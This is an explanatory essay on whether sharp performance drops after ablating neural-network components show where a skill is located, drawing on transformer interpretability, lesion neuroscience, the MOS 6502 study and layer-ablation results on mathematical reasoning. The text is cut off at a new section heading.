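# Inferring where a neural network holds a skill from sudden drops in performance

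## How removal experiments work and what a sharp drop is taken to show

In an ablation experiment, researchers disable one part of a trained neural network and measure how much worse the network then does at a task. They borrowed the method from neuroscience, which has long used damage to a brain region as evidence of what the region does, and now use it widely on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Removing a single part often has little effect, but in a few cases removing one part or a handful causes a performance cliff, which is a large, sudden fall in a score. A cliff can lead researchers to make a location claim, which is the claim that the missing part held or carried out the lost skill.

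In the preprint *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off as few as five attention heads, small components that a model has hundreds of. Scores on the benchmark for one skill fell by up to 60%, while scores on unrelated tasks mostly held, and the team concluded that language models have a modular organization. By contrast, Li and Subramani (2026) found in another preprint, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, that removing the heads and larger blocks behind one task hurt that task about as much as removing those behind a different task. The two teams used different methods to choose which parts to remove, so both sets of measurements may well be right. It is harder to determine what a drop in score shows about where a skill is located.

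### The parts and the stream that connects them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as two stages. The first is attention, in which several attention heads run in parallel, each moving information from the vectors of some tokens to the vector of another. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Its smallest units are neurons, each of which produces a single number. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely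 to come next.

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can remove on its own, such as a layer, a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or even a single weight (a learned number by which the network multiplies its signals). Components vary widely in size. The models that Li and Subramani studied each had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

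One might expect a network with a missing layer to produce nonsense, and some designs do. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers one at a time from two kinds of image classifier. In a 15-layer VGG network, where each layer's output is the next layer's only input, deleting any one layer brought accuracy down to chance. In a 110-layer residual network most deletions made no noticeable difference. Each block of a residual network computes

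output = input + f(input)

where f is the block's own contribution. Deleting the block leaves output = input, and the signal passes on without that contribution.

In a transformer, each layer takes its input from the residual stream, which is the running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and adds its own output to that sum. If a layer is removed, the rest of the sum still reaches the layers above. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-2-7B and reports that removing any one of 21 of them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.5. Removing either of the first two layers was catastrophic. For the far smaller SmolLM2-135M, *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists removal effects ranging from a 0.6% improvement in perplexity to a 63,419%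 deterioration.

This unevenness makes the location claim initially appealing. If removing any layer ruined performance, as in the VGG network, a sharp drop would not distinguish one layer from another. When most layers can be removed one at a time with little harm, a layer whose removal causes a sharp drop plainly does something the others fail to replace. That function may not be specific to one skill, though. Every later layer depends on the output of the first layers, and a model without them predicts even ordinary text badly, so a sharp drop after removing them is poor evidence that they hold arithmetic or French in particular.

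### An ablation, step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head carries a model's ability to add numbers. To remove the head, the researcher must choose a replacement for its output, because later layers will still use whatever value is there. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with the head's output on some other input.

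These choices delete different information. Many components never output zero in normal operation, so zero ablation can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) raises this objection and regards resample ablation as probably the most principled choice, since every value it inserts occurs naturally. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Suppose the head's output carries both "this text is English" and "the second number is 7". If all the test questions are sums written in English, mean ablation removes the information about the number and keeps the information about the language, while zero ablation removes both. A sharp drop that appears only under zero ablation may be caused as much by the inserted zeros as by the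 loss of information.

Next the researcher runs the same benchmark on the intact model and on the ablated one, and subtracts:

drop = accuracy of the intact model − accuracy with the component ablated

Some of the drop would follow from almost any damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare each ablation with a control, a random set of other components with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Their measure of necessity is

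necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the chosen set ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose the intact model scores 80%, the control ablation leaves 70%, and the chosen ablation leaves 10%. Necessity is then (70 − 10)/80, or 0.75. If the control had left only 15%, necessity would be about 0.06, and one could infer very little about the chosen set from the sharp drop.

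The choice of metric can also produce a sharp drop. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that when accuracy is the metric, all the credit may go to whichever of many contributors happens to push an answer over the threshold. If five components each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a wrong answer starts 4.5 ahead, the logit margin (the gap between the two logits) is +0.5 and the model answers correctly. Removing any one of the five lowers the margin to −0.5, and the model answers wrongly. On a benchmark made up of such questions, accuracy would fall from 100% to zero, even though the removed component supplied only a fifth of the support. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore put most trust in the margin, which would fall by 1.

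### Activation patching

Ablation shows which components break a behaviour when removed. Activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another, can also show which components bring a behaviour about. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens*. In the first two runs, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the experimenter uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's output with the same component's output from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that output carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

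The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Pasting an output from a good run into a corrupted one tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Pasting a corrupted output into a good run, which is the same operation as resample ablation, tests whether the original output was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that neither result implies the other. If a component C fires only when A and B both do, corrupting either A or B breaks the circuit, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it because B is still corrupt. If C fires when either A or B does, restoring A alone repairs the circuit, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it.

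### From a lost score to a located skill

Written out, the reasoning behind many location claims runs as follows.

1. The intact network does well on task T.
2. With component C ablated, its accuracy on T collapses.
3. Therefore the network needs C in order to do T.
4. Therefore C holds the skill that T measures.

A collapse in performance when C is removed shows that the network needs C, but only for the inputs tested, the replacement value chosen, the scoring method used, and a network that had no chance to retrain. Concluding that C holds the skill also requires assuming that a skill resides in whatever the network needs to perform it, which is not true in general. A model cannot add without the early processing that turns digits into usable vectors, and cannot name capital cities without similar processing of words, but nobody would say that this processing holds addition or geography.

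The word "holds" hides the gap, because it can stand for several different claims:

| Meaning of "C holds the skill" | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| C is necessary: the behaviour fails when C is disabled | Ablation, with a matched control |
| C is sufficient: restoring or inserting C's signal is enough to produce the behaviour | Patching from a good run into a corrupted one |
| C is specific: disabling C harms this skill and spares others | The same ablation scored on other tasks |
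| C stores the information the skill draws on | Independent knowledge of where training put it, or edits to C that change the content and nothing else |

Patching and ablation can give different results in real networks as well as in toy circuits. In the preprint *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), patching, or transplanting internal signals, restored a lost skill in 19 of 32 test cases, but mean ablation of the skill's readout coordinates (individual entries in the residual-stream vector) left accuracy unchanged in all 32. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), also a preprint, predicts this kind of difference from an idealized model and reports it in a trained network.

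Li and Subramani measured specificity most directly. For each of six tasks, they identified a circuit, the set of components most responsible for the behaviour. They then took the drop on a task after ablating its own circuit and subtracted the average drop on that task after ablating each of the other five. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points under one selection method and 5.4 under another. Most of these circuits had passed the necessity test, so specificity has to be tested separately. For circuits made of single neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, though few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Addition was an exception among the coarser circuits, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

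Storage is the hardest of the four to establish. A head that copies a name from earlier in the prompt may be necessary for the answer without storing any names. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers that patching and ablation identify as involved in recalling a fact with the layers where rewriting the weights changes the fact most effectively. The two profiles had a correlation of .98 in the model LLaDA but only .33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers whose causal scores had already dropped. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) accordingly treats causal involvement and editable storage as separate things to test for.

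### Three links in a chain

A sharp drop in performance can be badly misleading about where a network holds a skill. For example, a small hypothetical network answers addition questions with three components in a row. A picks the two numbers out of the question, B adds them, and C turns the sum into a written answer. B gets its input only from A, and C only from B.

Removing A, B or C alone cuts accuracy from 100% to zero. The three drops add up to 300 percentage points, although there were only 100 to lose. A rule that locates a skill wherever removal causes a sharp drop would therefore assign all of addition to each of the three parts. B could fairly be called the real location because it does the adding, but that conclusion depends on knowing the wiring, since the three ablation results are identical.

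Patching also fails to show which link in the chain of A, B and C holds the skill of addition. Pasting A's output from a run on "3 + 4" into a run on "2 + 2" makes the answer 7, because B and C process what they receive. Pasting B's or C's output gives 7 too, so every link passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. Scoring the ablations on a second task helps. If the network also subtracts, using A and C but a different middle component, then removing A or C ruins both tasks, while removing B ruins only addition.

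The separate drops add up to 300%, but removing all three components together lowers performance by only 100 points, which indicates that the drops do not behave like shares. The interaction effect is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, here −200. It is positive when two components can each do the whole job alone, because removing either one causes no drop and removing both causes a drop of 100. Backup components in real language models produce a milder form of this pattern. Veit and colleagues' VGG network is a real example of a chain, or close to one, and the cliff rule would place the entire ability to classify images in each of its 15 layers.

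### Damage to a network that reads digits

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ran an early study of this kind on image networks, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, to find out how such networks organize what they have learned. They mainly studied a tiny classifier for handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It labelled 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. They removed one unit at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero, and recorded accuracy overall and for each digit.

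Removing unit 12 caused the largest drop in overall accuracy, 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by around 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the rest. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by only 11.6 points, but the loss was mainly on the digit 1. Four of the 20 units had little effect when removed. Choosing the unit with the largest drop would therefore pick out unit 12, although unit 19 is more closely tied to a single digit. When ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers, removing a unit that serves only one of them can lower the total score by at most about a tenth, so the most specific components will tend not to produce the largest drops on a mixed benchmark.

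Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%. Applied in reverse, the cliff rule would imply that unit 3 holds an inability to recognize fives. Meyes and colleagues suggest instead that training gave up a few correct answers in one class to gain many more in the others. The rise may also come from how accuracy is measured. The ten digit labels compete for each image, and accuracy on fives counts only how many real fives receive the label 5. Damage that weakens the competing labels will therefore raise that figure even if the network is no better at distinguishing fives from other digits.

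The study also found pairs of units whose joint removal did more harm than the two separate removals added together. This is the opposite of the chain and a sign of redundancy. In VGG-19, a much larger image network, the researchers removed a quarter of the filters (groups of weights that detect a visual pattern) from each of the two most sensitive layers in turn, then retrained the damaged network. After one pass through the training data, it was within a percentage point of its original score. The recovery shows that the remaining parts could take over the work, so "the skill was in those filters" is at best a statement about the network before retraining. It does not prove that the information survived the damage, because retraining supplied it again.

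### Where a wrong location does damage

Engineers who prune a model, deleting components to make it smaller and faster, rely on judgements about which components matter for which tasks. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them with modest resources. One Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on classification benchmarks but only 63.4% on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where it has to generate the answer. Testing on classification alone would have made those layers seem redundant. The researchers also removed layers one at a time and called the results "diagnostic rather than predictive", since the effects of single removals need not add up to the effect of removing several.

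Model editing and unlearning, which aim to change or erase particular facts, depend more heavily on location. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning methods on models that had been trained to store invented people's phone numbers, email addresses and other details in preselected weights, so the correct location was known. Leading methods appeared to work because the models stopped giving out the details, but the methods had mostly altered other weights, and attacks could recover the data. A simple method aimed at the correct weights produced strong erasure that withstood the attacks much better. Knowing the true location is therefore useful, but a good score after an intervention is weak evidence that the location has been found.

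The same holds for safety, where Bair and colleagues say their results have implications. A developer who disables the part of a model thought to hold a dangerous ability, and sees the test score fall, may have erased the ability or may have blocked only one route to it. Boglioni and colleagues could tell the difference only because they had fixed the storage site before the model saw the data. Ordinary models have no such record, and they point out that using another attribution method as the reference would be circular, because it would measure how well two methods agree when both could be wrong.

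## A microprocessor with known wiring, and the brain studies behind the objection

Nobody can look up where an ordinary language model keeps a skill, but engineers know what every part of a microprocessor does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used that knowledge to check the methods of neuroscience, including the lesion study, the forerunner of ablation. They chose the MOS 6502, versions of which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. They treated the chip as if it were an unfamiliar animal, and three video games as its behaviours.

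### Disabling transistors one at a time

An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. A simulation based on that map is accurate enough to run real games, and Jonas and Kording used it to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They forced the input of one transistor at a time high, so that the switch stayed on, and started each game. If the system failed to draw the first frame, they counted that game as lost.

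| Games lost | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has. Jonas and Kording do not explain the difference.)

The 1,565 transistors in the top row may not be idle. If the games need a transistor to be on, forcing it on does no harm, so it looks dispensable. A chip also passes the test if it draws one frame and then crashes. The results therefore depend on the chosen replacement value and score, as they do in a neural network.

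The cliff rule implies that each of the 1,560 transistors in the bottom row holds all three games. Few people would conclude that, since a part that every game needs is more likely to be something like a power line or a clock. The 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game are easier to misinterpret. Each is necessary for one game but not for the other two, so it passes tests of both necessity and specificity, and someone could easily call some of them Donkey Kong transistors.

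### Why no transistor holds Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading". The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers (small stores on the chip). It may then write the result back to memory. Everything particular to Donkey Kong is in the game's program, which sits in memory outside the processor. The transistors make up logic gates, and the gates make up circuits such as adders, which any program can use.

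The games can still need different transistors, because they use the same circuits for different computations. Suppose that a transistor, once jammed on, spoils the carry when an adder combines two particular values. If Donkey Kong needs that sum before its first frame and the other games don't, only Donkey Kong fails. But the transistor's job is to help pass on a carry, whichever game is running. A fourth game that needed the same sum would fail too, and Jonas and Kording accordingly doubt that their results would generalize to other games. Whether a part appears specific to one task always depends on which other tasks the experimenter tried.

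They think the lesions were misleading partly because the processor was running video games. The lesions could have been more informative, they write, if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. For example, if one test program only added, another only compared numbers and a third only copied data, damage to the adder might stop the adding program but not the copying program. It would then be roughly correct to say that the damaged part is needed for addition. The experiment therefore shows that lesions can appear to find a function the machine doesn't have when the experimenter's names for behaviours don't match how the machine's functions are divided. It doesn't show that lesions are useless for finding functions. A mathematics benchmark is more like a video game than a single addition because it requires reading a question, choosing a method, calculating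 and writing out the answer.

### Howling radios and forgetful rats

The objection is much older than the chip experiment. Richard Gregory, a British psychologist of perception, thought that people who study the brain should know something about gadgets. *Concepts and Mechanisms of Perception* (Gregory, 1974) includes essays on the brain as an engineering problem and on the localization of function. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, he points out that a radio may howl when someone removes a part, but "it doesn't mean that that part in the radio was a suppressor for howling".

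An amplifier typically howls when some of its output leaks back into its input. Removing a part can start this feedback even if the part was there to do something else, such as keep a voltage steady. The howl therefore comes from how the remaining parts behave without the missing one. Similarly, the digit classifier got better at recognizing fives after Meyes and colleagues removed one unit.

Before Gregory made his argument about interpreting symptoms, the American psychologist Karl Lashley had questioned whether some habits have a location at all. He trained rats on tasks such as running a maze and destroyed parts of their cortex, the brain's outer layer. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reports that small lesions had no effect or only a brief one. In some experiments with larger lesions, memory loss depended on how much tissue he had destroyed and, within wide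 limits, not on where it was. He saw that this could mean either that the cells responsible were scattered widely and evenly, or that no cells were specialized for the habit. Experiments on habits that rats learned after the injury persuaded him that memory was a property of the whole mass of tissue. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, he used the name equipotentiality for the apparent capacity of intact parts of the brain to carry out functions lost with other parts.

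Lashley found that rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after damage to the visual cortex. The same damage also abolished the maze habit, but so did equally large damage anywhere else in the cortex. A researcher who had tested only the visual cortex could have wrongly concluded that the maze habit was stored there. Lashley avoided this mistake by making lesions of equal size elsewhere. Li and Subramani's size-matched random ablations serve the same purpose in language models.

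### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation occurs when damage impairs one task and spares another. It is weak evidence that the tasks depend on separate locations, because a harder task can fail first even when both depend on the same tissue. In Lashley's experiments, destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of up to 50%. The difference in difficulty can explain this result without a separate brain region for hard mazes.

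Hans-Lukas Teuber, a neuropsychologist, raised the same worry in 1955 about the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Damage there impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the ability to do so by touch was unharmed, that would not prove the region was specifically visual, because sight might be more vulnerable to such damage. Teuber therefore asked for a double dissociation, in which damage at site A impairs task X but not task Y, and damage at site B impairs Y but not X. A difference in difficulty alone cannot explain both results.

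Teuber wrote of "conclusive proof", but the philosopher Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains how the proof can fail. One problem, which he takes from the psychologist Tim Shallice, arises when one patient is more severely injured than the other. Suppose tasks X and Y depend on the same system, and that as damage increases, performance on X holds up and then collapses, while performance on Y declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95% on X and 70% on Y, and a severely injured one 10% on X and 30% on Y. The first patient does better on X than on Y and the second does better on Y than on X, which looks like a double dissociation even though only one system is damaged. To rule this out, each patient must do better than the other on one of the tasks, but here the second patient does worse on both. Researchers who compare two ablated models should likewise compare the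 models on each task, as well as the two tasks within each model.

Even when the scores cross over in this way, the two tasks may not have separate modules. In another of Shallice's examples, one patient sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and another has the opposite pattern. The cells that serve the two positions do the same kind of work, so it would be odd to call them different modules. Similarly, if disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation, though the chip has no module for either game.

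### A cut pathway between intact regions

A task can also fail because a signal no longer gets from one healthy region to another, which neurologists call disconnection. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. A picture shown only in the left half of the visual field then reaches only the right hemisphere, and the patient often can't name it, because the speech areas usually lie in the left. Recognition and speech both still work, since the patient may pick out the matching object with the left hand and can name things seen on the right.

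Damage to a region can have the same effect if it also cuts fibres that only pass through it. The same problem arises in the three-part addition network described earlier, where ablation alone doesn't distinguish a missing adder from one that receives no input.

Lashley's own evidence is a reason not to assume disconnection whenever a deficit is hard to explain. He made long cuts between areas of the rat cortex and rarely detected any symptoms unless he had also destroyed much tissue. In the most capable rat he had studied, he had cut through the cortex and the fibres beneath it along the whole length of each hemisphere. He acknowledged that some long pathways are more specific in humans. The effect of cutting a connection therefore needs to be tested in each system.

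### Double dissociation in a network without modules

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) tested the inference on a connectionist network, a set of simple units with weighted connections that learn from examples. The network came from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), a study of a reading disorder in which a person may read "forest" aloud as "tree". The network pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separate component for any class of words.

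The network's feed-forward connections carried a signal from the spelling of a word to units that represented features of its meaning. Recurrent connections looped from these meaning units back to them, which let the network refine a rough first version of the meaning. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words therefore made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

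When Plaut then damaged the feed-forward connections, the network mainly got worse at reading abstract words. Damaging the recurrent connections instead mainly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, to different degrees, so the network had no separate module for either kind. The standard reasoning would still take these results as evidence for two modules, one that reads abstract words and another that reads concrete words.

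The averages also hid a lot of variation. Equally severe lesions had different effects depending on which connections they hit, and random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. A researcher with one patient of each kind could easily attribute the difference to the wrong pathway. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, report apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and interpret them as the two tails of a bell curve. Someone who ablates hundreds of components and reports the two most lopsided results runs the same risk, because some components will look specific by chance. The obvious remedy is to test those components again on new questions.

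It is debatable whether Plaut's network lacked modules. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that the disagreement is mostly about terminology. He and Nick Chater had concluded in 1995 that damage to a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations, provided that the network is large enough to keep individual units from acting as modules. If Plaut's two sets of connections count as modules, the double dissociation did point to a real division of labour, with one set taking spelling to meaning and the other cleaning up the meaning. It would be a mistake, though, to name the two sets after abstract and concrete words. Bullinaria also describes a case that is harder to explain this way, in which general damage to a distributed network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones.

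### What lesion evidence can still establish

Davies replies that cognitive neuropsychologists never needed double dissociation to be a logical proof. Like other scientists, they infer the best available explanation, and a dissociation counts as evidence if it makes one theory more credible than its rivals. His examples include two patients with memory disorders. The dominant theory in the 1960s was that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, could repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events. This fitted the theory, since long-term memory might need everything short-term memory needs and something more.

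The case of patient KF forced researchers to revise the theory. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. When Shallice first heard of the case, he said it was theoretically impossible. KF's results favoured theories with a second route into long-term memory, and researchers could draw this conclusion without knowing where in the brain either kind of memory was.

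A well-measured dissociation therefore shows that two tasks make different demands on a system. This is true even of the chip, where Donkey Kong and Pitfall need somewhat different sets of transistors to start. Showing where a skill is located takes other evidence. Chater holds that, as a general principle, double dissociation cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be weighed alongside experimental and computational evidence. Davies argues that the site of the damage can make a dissociation more informative. For instance, if two patients have injuries in well-separated places, their deficits are harder to explain as mild and severe damage to one system.

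Using more methods does not help if they share a weakness. Jonas and Kording also recorded when each transistor switched on, and found a few whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They knew from the circuit that these transistors had no direct role in setting brightness. Someone who also found that disabling such a transistor stopped the picture would have two results supporting the false conclusion that it did. A more demanding check starts from a hypothesis about what the part computes. If a circuit is an adder, its output should be correct for every pair of inputs, including pairs that no game has used. Jonas and Kording suggest something similar when they say that knowing the chip had adders would have let them search for one.

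### How a trained transformer differs

A processor runs programs stored elsewhere, but a language model's knowledge of French or arithmetic must be somewhere in its weights, apart from what is in the prompt. It is therefore reasonable to ask where a transformer holds a skill, though it was never reasonable to ask this about the 6502 and Donkey Kong. The skill may still be spread across most of the network, as Lashley thought the maze habit was spread across the cortex.

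Single failures also do much more damage on the chip than in LLaMA-2-7B. On the chip, 44% of the transistors stopped every game when disabled individually, whereas most layers in LLaMA-2-7B could be removed individually with little harm. The chip mainly shows how a sharp drop in performance can lead researchers to overstate a part's role. In a transformer, the opposite error is also likely, because backup components can hide the loss of an important part.

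Someone who studies a transformer has nearly ideal conditions compared with a neurologist. Brain injuries vary in size and place, no two patients start with the same brain, and people recover or find other ways to do a task. Cognitive neuropsychologists have to assume that healthy people share the same mental architecture and that the undamaged parts go on working as before. A researcher can damage an exact copy of a model, ask it the same questions, and undo the damage afterwards. The remaining weights do not change, but later components receive different inputs and can respond differently, so researchers still need to check the assumption that undamaged parts work as before.

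The chip's great advantage is that its engineers know its functional modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain divides up in the same way. Transformers are in between, because their designers decide where one attention head ends and the next begins, but training determines what each head does. A skill may take up part of one head or small parts of many. Researchers try to find out how closely the divisions between heads match the divisions between skills by removing a few heads and checking whether one skill is damaged and others are spared.

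## Mathematical reasoning and the layers that seem to carry it

Removing a whole layer, a much larger piece than an attention head, has produced some of the sharpest drops in performance in language models. The preprint *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing one particular layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, or either of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, eliminated most of the model's accuracy in mathematics. No layer stood out in the same way when the models answered trivia questions. The preprint concludes that mathematical reasoning takes place in specialized layers that form during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

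After pre-training, developers usually post-train a model for particular purposes, which can make it much better at mathematics. The team wanted to know whether post-training builds new mechanisms or improves existing ones.

### Zeroing one layer at a time

They tested four variants of each model: the base model, with pre-training only; one trained to follow instructions; one trained on a stronger model's answers (distillation); and one trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. To remove a layer, they set every weight in its attention and MLP blocks to zero.

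Each damaged model then answered 1,000 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and the 500 harder problems of MATH500. For comparison, it also answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 28 | 32 |
| Critical layers for mathematics | 23, and its neighbours to a lesser extent | 15 and 18 |
| Block responsible | Attention and MLP both contribute | Both at layer 15, almost entirely the MLP at layer 18 |
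| Largest drop in mathematics | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Largest drop on TriviaQA | 10–30% | 10–30% |

(The comparison leaves aside a few of the earliest layers, whose loss ends coherent text altogether.)

The same layers were critical in nearly all the variants, at all five difficulty levels of MATH500 and in all seven of its subject categories. The design also includes a control like Lashley's, because removing any of the other layers is a lesion of the same kind and about the same size, so the result can't be explained as the effect of removing just any layer.

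The team also removed the attention and MLP blocks separately in the instruction-tuned models, which makes the claim more precise for one layer. At Llama's layer 18, zeroing the MLP block alone did about as much harm as zeroing the whole layer, and zeroing the attention block did little. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, another preprint (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports a compatible result. In a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single attention heads from layer 18 lowered the GSM8K score by at most about 1.5 percentage points. At Qwen's layer 23, by contrast, neither block alone accounts for the damage.

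### What changes in the critical layers

Nepal and colleagues also looked for a sign of what the critical layers do. They ran a long prompt through each model once, sorted the token vectors at the first layer into 50 clusters of similar vectors, and repeated the sorting at each later layer. They then compared each later grouping D with the first grouping C by a measure called normalized mutual information:

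NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2)

H measures how widely a grouping spreads the tokens over its clusters. I measures how much knowing a token's cluster in one grouping helps predict its cluster in the other. The result is 1 when the two groupings match exactly and 0 when they are independent.

On a prompt of 14 mathematics problems with their solutions, the score started high and fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. The critical layers lie inside these ranges. On a prompt of 20 trivia questions with answers, the score hardly changed. The team conjectures that early layers group tokens by type, with numbers together and operators together, and that the critical layers mix the types because reasoning requires relating them.

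They call this analysis exploratory, and it is weak evidence about reasoning. They suggest that the trivia score stayed flat because trivia questions contain fewer types of token. If so, the measure may respond to variety in the text, and a price list full of numbers and symbols might produce the same fall without any reasoning. The mathematics prompt also included the solutions, so the models didn't have to work them out.

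They also list as limits that their ablations removed whole layers and blocks rather than finer circuits, that they tested two model families of similar size and relied mainly on accuracy, and that they left the joint effects of several layers for later work.

### A correct plan with wrong divisions

One of the printed answers suggests a narrower interpretation than the title does. The problem asks how many hours Joy will need to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The intact Qwen base model calculates her speed as 0.4 pages per minute, divides 120 by 0.4 to get 300 minutes, and converts this to 5 hours.

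Without layer 23, the model sets out the same three steps in fluent English. It gets the right rate, 0.4 pages per minute, but gives 120/0.4 as 2,400. To convert to hours, it correctly rewrites 2,400/60 as 120/3, then wrongly equates that with 60/2 and arrives at 30 hours.

Llama without layer 15 makes errors of the same kind. It calculates 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5, correctly multiplies 120 by 4, and then converts 480 minutes into 96 hours instead of 8. Shrestha and colleagues, from the same laboratory and with several of the same team members, give an answer from another pruned model. Asked how many eggs some chickens lay in a week, the model correctly finds that there are 32 chickens, but then gives 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

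In all three cases the model interpreted the question correctly, chose the right operations and put them in the right order, but got the calculation wrong. Most people would call the part it got right the reasoning. Three examples picked by researchers can't show how common this pattern is, but they do show that a collapse on a test of mathematical reasoning can come from the loss of a narrower skill. The scoring is also harsh, since a correct plan with one wrong division gets the same mark as gibberish.

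### How small errors compound

Suppose that an answer takes n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. The final answer is right only if every step is, so

accuracy = pⁿ

| Chance of getting one step right | Accuracy on a one-step question | Accuracy on a 20-step question |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 98.5% | 98.5% | 74% |
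| 92% | 92% | 19% |

The top row could be an intact model, the middle row the same model without an ordinary layer, and the bottom row the model without a critical one. From the top row to the bottom, accuracy on the long questions falls by 79% of its original value, which is within the range that Nepal and colleagues report for mathematics. Accuracy on the one-step question falls by less than 8%. The only change is a modest rise in the rate of slips of every kind, but a researcher who saw only the final scores might conclude that the missing layer holds multi-step reasoning.

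How far this explanation can go depends on n. If removing a layer changes the chance of getting a step right from p to q, the new accuracy divided by the old is (q/p)ⁿ, and one can work out how much reliability each step must have lost:

| Steps in the answer | Loss per step behind a 60% drop | Loss per step behind an 80% drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 26% | 42% |
| 10 | 9% | 15% |
| 20 | 4% | 8% |

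The question about Joy has three calculations. If only those steps matter, a sudden 60 to 80% drop in accuracy requires each to become 26 to 42% less reliable, which is serious damage. But a model also has to copy the right numbers from the question, keep track of units and write down each intermediate result, so the true number of steps may be several times higher. Until someone measures accuracy at each step, we can't tell whether the drop comes from severe damage to a few steps or slight damage to many.

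The formula also oversimplifies how models answer questions. A model sometimes notices and corrects a mistake, which makes performance fall more gradually. Mixing easy and hard questions has the same effect, because a damaged model can still answer easy questions when it fails the hard ones.

### How choosing a token creates a threshold

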